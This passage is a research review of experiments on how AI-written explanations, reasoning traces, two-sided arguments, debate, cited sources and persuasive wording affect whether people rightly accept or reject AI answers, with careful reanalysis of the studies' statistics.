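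Some measures also require a first answer from the person. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 10 report how often people with a wrong first answer switch to correct advice, and 9 report how often people with a right first answer resist wrong advice. Such measures are of little use when people don't know how to start answering.

### Exam problems beyond the readers' reach

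Palod and colleagues designed their experiment to study people who cannot check the answer. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the JEE Advanced, a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but, in most cases, not enough to solve the problem. Half the answers they judged were wrong, and they earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

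The experimenters randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided justification or a two-sided explanation. For the one-sided version, the prompt told a model to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. For the two-sided version, a model argued both for and against the answer. (Researchers have tried similar contrastive explanations in fact-checking, where people can also consult sources.)

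| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | Gap between acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 6 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 15 points |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 16 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 21 points |

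Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their figures show that every kind of explanation reduced false trust compared with giving only the answer. Yet their introduction states that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased it, and their results section contains no significance tests.

The share of wrong answers accepted fits their argument better, since one-sided justifications raised it by about four points. For reasoning traces, even the direction of the effect is unclear. The paper also reports precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers accepted). Because half the answers were wrong, these give a second estimate:

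wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the answer-only group this is 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 55% for traces, 52% for summaries, 58% for one-sided justifications and 47% for two-sided explanations. These results differ slightly from the table, probably because the paper's calculations include slightly different numbers of participants. By this estimate, traces raised acceptance of wrong answers by two percentage points, but the direct figures show no difference.

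In this sample, traces clearly made people accept more of the right answers. One-sided justifications did too, although a model had argued just as firmly for the wrong answers. Perhaps sound arguments are easier to follow than arguments for something false, and some readers noticed that the false ones were strained.

### Do only two-sided explanations help?

Readers of traces and readers of two-sided explanations both judged 60.4% of answers correctly, and d′ comes to 0.57 for traces and 0.54 for two-sided explanations. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that only the two-sided explanation genuinely improves people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

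Compared with the answer alone, the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Summaries did too, by smaller margins, although Palod and colleagues also make the narrower claim that only the two-sided explanation did both.

The main difference between the two formats is that people accept answers more readily after reading traces than after reading two-sided explanations. If the model were right 90% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, readers of traces would judge 72% of answers correctly and readers of two-sided explanations 66%. Accepting every answer would be more accurate than either. When half the answers are wrong, readers of both formats are equally accurate, so two-sided explanations are preferable if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

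These differences could be due to chance. The percentages for the answer-only and two-sided groups correspond to 192 judgments each, which is 24 people rather than 25. Each group accepted 110 answers, of which 52 were wrong in the answer-only group and 45 in the two-sided group. The evidence that two-sided explanations protect people from wrong answers is therefore a difference of seven judgments. If the format had no effect and the judgments were independent, a difference at least that large would occur about 31% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a difference at least as large as the wider one between one-sided and two-sided explanations would occur about 12% of the time.

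An experiment would need about 730 judgments of wrong answers in each condition, or more than 180 people judging four each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of seven points. Palod and colleagues had 125 participants in total, while the studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* averaged about 309. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested other ways of reducing over-reliance, planned for 100 participants per condition.

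Half of the problems were the same for everyone, and two of these came with wrong answers. This makes the comparison between groups fairer, but it means about half of the judgments of wrong answers concern those two problems. One unusually convincing argument for a wrong answer could change the result for a whole condition.

The results, split by how well people thought they knew each problem, give little support to two-sided explanations where they should matter most, on problems people said they could not solve. On those problems, people judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a trace, 56.7% with a two-sided explanation and 46.7% with the answer alone. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was also lowest with a trace. Two-sided explanations did best only when people thought they might solve the problem given more time, at 64.0% compared with 61.7% for traces. When people said they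 knew the answer at once, they did best with no explanation, at 80.0%. The subgroups are small, so the order within them could easily change.

Still, objections plausibly help most when a reader can weigh them. In one of the paper's examples, the model solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer lists only mistakes that someone *could* make, such as a sign error that would lead to option B, not any that the model made. A reader who can integrate will dismiss these objections, but other readers learn only that errors are possible, which is true of every answer.

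The experimenters also asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of one-sided justifications and 56.5% of traces, even though a different model had written the justifications. When people called a trace helpful, they had accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and had correctly judged whether it was right 55.8% of the time. When they called a trace unhelpful, they had accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time.

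Palod and colleagues conclude that people get worse at detecting errors as explanations become more convincing. But people rated the explanation after judging the answer, so those who had just accepted an answer may have been inclined to call its explanation helpful. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar pattern with chains of thought. People's trust depended most on whether they agreed with the answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

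Other work does support the concern about one-sided explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), LLM explanations increased reliance but barely changed accuracy, and much of the increase in reliance came from trials where the prediction was wrong.

### Disagreement from a second source

The same model wrote both sides of each two-sided explanation. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested whether it matters where the opposing argument comes from. Its 178 participants judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People do little better than chance on this task, and no explanation can prove the answer. A classifier advised the participants and was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews.

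One group saw only a classifier's prediction, and a second also saw the words that supported it. A third saw all of this plus the prediction and supporting words of a second classifier that disagreed. A fourth saw the words for and against the prediction, all from the first classifier. People who saw the second classifier's disagreement accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than those who saw only the first classifier's prediction and supporting words. They also accepted fewer than those who saw both sides from one classifier, so the extra information does not fully explain the difference. The explanations used by Palod and colleagues resemble the less effective version in which one classifier gives both sides.

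However, accuracy did not change significantly. If it stayed exactly the same, people must also have rejected more of the right predictions. With 12 right predictions and 8 wrong ones, a 15-point fall in acceptance of the wrong ones would imply a 10-point fall for the right ones. Much of the effect probably came from people being more cautious in general. The supporting words alone did not increase over-reliance, although Reingold and colleagues had expected them to.

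*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate between two models. People first chose between a true and a false statement on subjects they were unlikely to know well, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When people instead questioned a single model that argued for one assigned statement, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

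This is better evidence for hearing both sides than the exam experiment, because the same people answered before and after, and their improvement was statistically significant. Debate's advantage over a single advocate is less certain, because the debate group began below chance and had more room to improve. The groups were also small, with 92 and 80 people judging by the percentages, and a difference in final accuracy as large as theirs would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

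The advantage of debate also varied in earlier studies. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose correctly after 88% of debates and 78% of sessions with a single advocate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after hearing one person. When AI systems took these roles, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after hearing one system. This was partly because the AI systems of the time, which argued much less well than today's, were poor at defending a wrong answer. A single weak advocate misleads fewer judges, so debate has fewer mistakes to correct.

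A debate also differs from a list of points for and against because each side can reply. If one side only speculated about a sign error, the other could show that there was none.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations made a large difference to accuracy on one task but almost none on RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options.

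In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the picture had influenced a specialised image model.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
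| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they also saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The increase in confidence was small, and may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time rather than from the explanation. A control group that saw the AI's answer again, without an explanation, would have tested this.

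A second experiment gave 100 students ten puzzles each, in five groups of 20. The AI was right about six puzzles and wrong about four. Students without AI solved 24.6%, and the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among the four. Students who read Claude's explanations agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students who instead saw the probability that the image model gave to each option corrected 37.5%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the two groups saw different models' answers to different sets of puzzles.

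In the third experiment, Cohen and colleagues used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty students in four groups answered ten questions each, and ChatGPT-5 again answered six correctly.

| Shown with the model's answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
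| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the LLM explanations improved both columns. A student who always copied the model would have scored 60%, so the group average of 72.5% can't come from students simply accepting more of the model's answers. They were telling right answers from wrong ones, but they still corrected fewer than half of the model's errors.

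Students counted as having "corrected" the model only if they rejected its answer and then picked the right one. Those who rejected it but chose another wrong option counted as failures, so the figures can't be compared directly with the rejection rates in the exam experiment.

The paper reports identical statistics for its overall tests of accuracy and of error correction, which is probably a copying error. The improvement still looks well supported, because separate comparisons confirm the advantage in accuracy. Corrections rose from 22 of 80 with the answer alone to 38 of 80 with LLM explanations. If the judgments were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But they may not be independent, because all 80 judgments in each group concern the same four wrong answers. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the model's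 answer alone helped or hindered people.

### Why the task matters

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. An LSAT explanation uses the same words as the question, and a reader can compare them line by line. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn phrases about rows and shapes back into a picture. Claude also had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers added the counts to its prompt.

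The prompts may be another reason. For the puzzles, Claude explained only the option it thought best, in three or four lines. For the LSAT, ChatGPT-5 wrote one or two sentences about every option, summarizing the option and how it related to the argument. The successful LSAT explanations were therefore closer to two-sided ones, and they were structured in that their content followed a fixed form. When the model chose wrongly, the reader could still see a description of the right option.

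Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks, models and explanations all differed, so their experiments can't isolate any one cause. A direct test would use the same LSAT questions and show one group an explanation of every option and another group an explanation of only the chosen option. If the first group did much better, the form of the explanation would matter more than the kind of task.

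Explaining every option may not be enough if each explanation argues for its option. The expert explanations came from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an earlier experiment with LSAT questions. Its researchers took the explanations of right answers from a preparation book and wrote a supporting argument for each of the other options. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), that experiment found no observable improvement from explanations, and its researchers suspected over-reliance.

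The most important difference between the tasks is how far an explanation lets a person check the answer. An explanation of a maze can be a highlighted path, which anyone can follow to see whether it hits a wall. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), such paths reduced over-reliance on the AI in hard mazes, which take a lot of effort to solve alone. A reader can partly check the answer to an LSAT question, because everything needed is on the page and a good explanation shows where to look. Checking the solution to an exam problem takes physics or calculus that a reader can't learn from a 250-word explanation. The explanations of the hotel reviews only point out words that make one verdict seem more likely, so the reader can't use them to check the answer.

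Berger and colleagues suggest not asking people to judge AI advice when they can solve the problem themselves but judge advice badly. In their procedure, one person and an AI system answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, and it was clearly more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three comparisons, all involving hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51.1% of the time. A second opinion from someone who is guessing adds nothing, so the procedure would not have helped the participants who couldn't solve the exam problems.

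## Experiments where people can check the evidence

Highlighted paths through a maze are useful because people can easily check them. Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this observation in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. If so, people should make better decisions when they can compare an explanation with the documents or pictures behind it. Several experiments have let people make this comparison.

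### The verifiability argument

Fok and Weld's standard of success is complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. Trust can't achieve this. If the AI is right 78% of the time, someone who accepts every answer will also be right 78% of the time. Suppose instead that the person can always tell whether the AI is right, and solves the problem alone when it is wrong. Then

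team accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the problems that the AI gets wrong. Even a terrible adviser helps under these conditions. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that classifies only 10% of images correctly raises the accuracy of a person who is right 80% of the time to 82%.

They compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science. Deciding whether a network can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match can take a very long time, but anyone can quickly check a finished colouring. Similarly, anyone can check a proposed path through a maze to confirm that the maze has a way out. If the path runs through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out.

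Whether people can use an explanation to check an answer depends on more than its format. Highlighting "born in Ulm" in a trusted article settles where Einstein was born, but highlighting a sentence about wonderful special effects doesn't settle whether a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The question matters too. Fok and Weld predict that when an AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, showing the path to its chosen exit won't help people check the answer, but showing the shortest path to each exit will. Their prediction fits the success of the LSAT explanations that covered every option.

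Their evidence is a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations in 24 of these tasks did not let people verify the AI's answer, and 21 of those 24 tasks showed no complementary performance. The other three did, but people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. All five tasks with verifiable explanations showed complementary performance.

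The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves classified the explanations after the results were known, and it is hard to separate verifiable explanations from unverifiable ones. They count explanations of logic questions as unverifiable, yet students in Cohen and colleagues' study who read explanations of LSAT questions did better than the model alone. Either the students could partly check those explanations, which is possible because Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree, or explanations can help even when people can't check them.

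On this theory, faithfulness matters little for a single decision if the reader can confirm the answer. Fok and Weld don't extend this to audits, which depend on faithfulness.

### Explanations against search results

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with the evidence itself. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. GPT-3.5, a 2023 model now long out of date, read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim, judged whether it was true and explained why. The model was right about 78% of the claims.

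| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they agreed with it 65% of the time. At the rates in the table, explanations lead to higher accuracy than passages only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time.

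Showing people explanations both for and against a claim reduced over-reliance, but they then lost much of the benefit of correct explanations. They no longer had a verdict to follow, and GPT-3.5 could write convincing arguments for false claims. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers in games won. The supporting explanation repeated this, while the opposing one correctly ranked him fifth, and some people believed the supporting one.

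The group that saw both passages and an explanation provides the best test of the verifiability argument, because its members could check the explanation against the passages. If they had caught every wrong explanation and then done as well as the people who saw only passages, they would have been right about 90% of the time. The figures in the table imply that they were right about 77% of the time, no better than GPT-3.5 alone. They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they probably did read the passages. The paper's introduction states that adding passages significantly reduced over-reliance, but its results section reports that the improvement over explanations alone was not significant (p = 0.15). With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

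The passages contained all the evidence needed to judge 81.5% of the claims. GPT-3.5 was right about 80.4% of these claims but only 67.6% of the rest, so a disproportionate share of its errors were on claims that people couldn't fully check from the passages.

People who saw only an explanation sometimes caught its errors, most often because it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called this false, then named a place in Massachusetts where he died and a cemetery in New York where he was buried.

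### Sources that few people open

Chatbots usually offer evidence as links that readers have to open. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question, and half its answers were wrong. The researchers independently varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with three links. They generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Palod and colleagues produced their one-sided justifications in much the same way.

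| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

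Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10 percentage points. When people saw both sources and an explanation, they agreed with 76.9% of wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw the answer alone. Even in the best condition, people did little better than chance.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one for every question that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't open one and 19.5% when there were no links. Opening a link may have helped, but people who open links may also be more careful. When Theta was wrong, more than two-fifths of the overall gain in correct answers from providing sources came from cases where the participant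 opened no links, perhaps because seeing links prompted people to think harder.

The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, but people who opened them still accepted 63% of Theta's wrong answers. A source only helps if the reader finds the relevant part and notices the conflict. In a smaller study by the same researchers, ChatGPT used the wrong size for a Go board when calculating how many grains of rice would go on its last square. One participant accepted the answer at first, then checked the sources and corrected it. A cited source can help people check an answer whether or not the model really used it.

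People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so something else about those three questions could explain the difference. People agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so the contradictions seem mainly to have removed the extra agreement that explanations produced.

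### Evidence inside the interface

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict and its stated certainty. They made the evidence easier to reach by putting two evidence documents on the same screen, in boxes that people could open with a click. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation.

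For example, one claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it takes to build. The AI system labelled this false, and the explanation quoted a document that said a windmill on a good site could generate that much within three years. A reader could open the document and find the quotation.

This time, almost two-thirds of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Explanations replaced some of this reading, since 83% of the group without them opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups that had them.

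| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between groups were not significant, and Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily increase over-reliance when people have access to evidence. The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment does not rule out a harmful effect. Each group made about 280 judgments of wrong verdicts. If these were independent, explaining the verdict could have raised the use of wrong verdicts by as much as 12 points. Kim and colleagues found an increase of 8.7 points when they added explanations to sources, so the two experiments don't conflict.

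Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Its rates also aren't comparable with those for Theta, because people chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so someone with doubts could reject a wrong verdict without working out the right one.

Warren and colleagues originally asked people to judge whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI's verdicts and explanations, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit. Readers with clear evidence and enough time may have little need for the explanation.

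The researchers also removed the names of the sources and told people to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. People objected to the missing names, and some took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. Outside an experiment, readers have to judge a document's source as well as its content.

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) found the same interest in sources among 406 crowdworkers and journalists, who assessed news articles with the help of an AI system's truthfulness rating. One group saw only the rating. A second also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw a prose explanation instead.

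Highlights and prose explanations both significantly raised ratings of usefulness and understandability, with no significant difference between the two. Accuracy did not improve as consistently. Prose gave the highest median accuracy among both crowdworkers and journalists, but also a wider spread of results. The abstract says that explanations did not consistently improve performance, while the results section says that they improved it. The abstract is the safer summary because the paper compares accuracy using medians and spread, without a significance test.

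Human experts wrote the prose in this experiment, using material from the fact-checking site Snopes to imitate an ideal AI explanation. An LLM's explanations might have helped less. The experts also paraphrased outside sources, so readers had to take much of the prose on trust. When Schmitt and colleagues asked what else would help, readers most often requested information about the article's source.

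### The same picture for lay people and doctors

Anyone who can read can compare a claim with a document, but interpreting a photograph of a mole takes training. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested how much this matters.

In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An AI system diagnosed ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Some people saw only its diagnosis and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the diagnosis, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The table shows by how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with this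 help.

| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

LLM explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They also gave the largest overall gain, because the AI was usually right. At the rates measured here, they help more than the diagnosis alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The extra harm when the AI was wrong was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035), and each person saw only two wrong diagnoses.

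The lay participants did not achieve complementary performance. Their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but they would have scored 83.3% by copying the AI. Their accuracy on harmless moles rose by about 11 points. Each person saw equal numbers of harmless moles and melanomas, which implies that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point. If missing a cancer is worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor, most of the improvement was on the cases where errors do less harm.

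In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation said that one half of the mole did not match the other. A lay reader could look at the picture, see that the mole was indeed uneven, and feel that they had checked the diagnosis. But harmless moles can be uneven too. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations rarely invented signs of disease, but they often relied on features that were ambiguous or only partly present. (The prompt may also have encouraged a confident tone.)

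The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three diagnoses for each, without being told which 34 conditions were possible. On their own, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. Any kind of AI help raised this, by 21.5 points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the bare diagnosis and 17.7 with an LLM explanation, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.268). In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, which is true of the averages but not well established.

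Wrong AI diagnoses barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. In Zewe's article, Xu says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the AI's diagnosis with it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

This interpretation is plausible, but accuracy is a poor test of it here. Physicians who were right only about one time in nine could not get much less accurate. If they replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, their score stayed the same. They also made limited use of good advice. About 79% of the AI's diagnoses were right, but with its help the physicians put the right diagnosis first only about 33% of the time and included it among their three about 60% of the time.

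A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence, because they did the same task as the physicians. The students relied more on the AI than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. LLM explanations also raised the correlation between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy, from 0.08 without AI to 0.49.

### Who can use the evidence

Even expert doctors can miss an AI's mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both the benefit and the harm named in its title. But explanations can help experts more than they did in the skin study. In an experiment on radiology cases by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), physicians' diagnoses were 7.2% more accurate with an LLM's step-by-step reasoning than with no explanation, and 9.7% more accurate than with a differential diagnosis, a structured format that lists possible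 conditions. The researchers think the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. This result fits the verifiability argument well, because a radiologist can compare each step with the case and with what they know of the disease.

Lay readers benefit from evidence when it is in ordinary language and bears directly on the answer. Sources made participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment less likely to accept wrong answers. In another experiment, people who read only Wikipedia passages did better on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong than people who read only its explanations. Adding an explanation to the evidence seemed to reduce this benefit in both experiments, although the difference in the smaller one could be due to chance. People may read the evidence less critically once they have seen an argument for one answer.

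A designer could therefore show the evidence first and ask for a judgment before revealing the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues recommend a similar order for clinicians. When physicians saw the AI's diagnosis and an LLM explanation first, the share who were right only on cases the AI also got right was 19 percentage points higher than when they saw them later. But with about 19 physicians in each condition, that difference is only three or four people, and the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Showing the evidence first also can't help people who don't know how to interpret it. Someone who can't tell a melanoma from an uneven mole will still be guessing, and a second opinion from a doctor is more useful to them than a clearer explanation.

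## How fluency, length and layout affect credibility

An argument for one answer may sway people through its wording, length, layout or false claims. The one-sided justifications in the exam experiment could have worked in any of these ways. Other researchers have tried to vary these four features separately, though a prompt that changes one often changes another.

### Persuasive wording

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and colleagues tested the wording of explanations on 320 people. Half judged whether a person described in census data earned more than $108,000 a year, and half judged whether a school student would pass a class. GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation that was plain, persuasive, or deliberately full of propaganda and logical fallacies. In the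 propaganda style, GPT-4o described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The three styles were similar in average length and reading difficulty.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected more persuasive wording to lower it and to raise reliance. Reliance was highest with the plain explanations, and significantly higher than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). It seemed to decline with propaganda, but the paper reports no significant difference between the three styles. The study therefore gives clearer evidence that having an explanation affects reliance than that its persuasiveness does.

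GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases. At that rate, if participants rely on it more and their accuracy stays the same, their acceptance of wrong predictions must rise by 2.3 percentage points for every point their acceptance of correct ones rises. Participants in this experiment learned after every case whether they had been correct, which few chatbot users do. Persuasive wording might have more effect on people who don't get this feedback.

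More confident wording doesn't always persuade people more. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate their belief in a statement from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. The responses were hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or insistent ("Undoubtedly"). Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after insistent ones. Compared with hedging, only the neutral tone made people significantly more likely to change sides. In the fact-checking half of the experiment, the AI was always right, so moving towards its position raised people's accuracy from 63.3% to 80.0%. The experiment therefore can't show which responses mislead people.

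Smoother text seemed more credible in *Lost Before Translation* (2026). Participants read two texts about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after they had been passed from one AI to another about a hundred times. On a seven-point scale, trust in one text was 3.56 for the original and 4.30 for the final version. For the other text, it was 3.19 and 4.36. However, the AIs had also made hedged statements more assertive, so the two groups were judging partly different claims.

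### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of length. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some questions were trivia. Others were multiple-choice, up to professional difficulty, and few participants knew enough to answer them alone.

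To see how realistic the estimates were, the researchers sorted them into bands (such as 80% to 90%) and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of estimates in the band) × |average estimate − share of answers that were right|

People's estimates of how likely GPT-3.5's multiple-choice answers were to be right were off by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants overall rated the right one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking answers by the models' own internal probabilities put the right one higher 75% to 78% of the time.

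A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest responses gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People's confidence rose with each increase in length, but they got no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is chance.

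Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read superficially and treated length as a sign of accuracy. But the longer explanations also contained more reasons. A careful reader who didn't know enough physics to judge those reasons would also become more confident without getting better at spotting errors. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by padding a short explanation with sentences that only repeat its claims. If the padding raised confidence as much as new reasons did, length itself would be the cause.

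The experiment by Wu and colleagues has the same ambiguity. Their detailed responses cited at least two sources, facts and statistics, while the brief ones had one source, one fact and at most one statistic. The detailed responses changed beliefs more. The paper reports an average change of 11.6 points for both kinds, but this must be an error, because its other averages imply about 14.7 for the detailed ones.

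Readers may not notice that length affects them. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), only 26% of participants said they relied on length when judging posts, compared with 79% for writing style and 61% for formatting. The measured effect of length comes from different people judging different texts, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a survey that asks readers what influences them could easily miss the effect of length.

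Steyvers and colleagues also found that stated certainty had a strong effect. People thought an answer was more likely to be correct when the model wrote that it was "sure" than when it was "somewhat sure" or "not sure". When the researchers kept only the judgments where this wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were more realistic and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help people find a better one.

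Asking a model for a particular tone can also change the reasons it gives. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When the prompt told it to sound unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

### Headings, steps and interfaces

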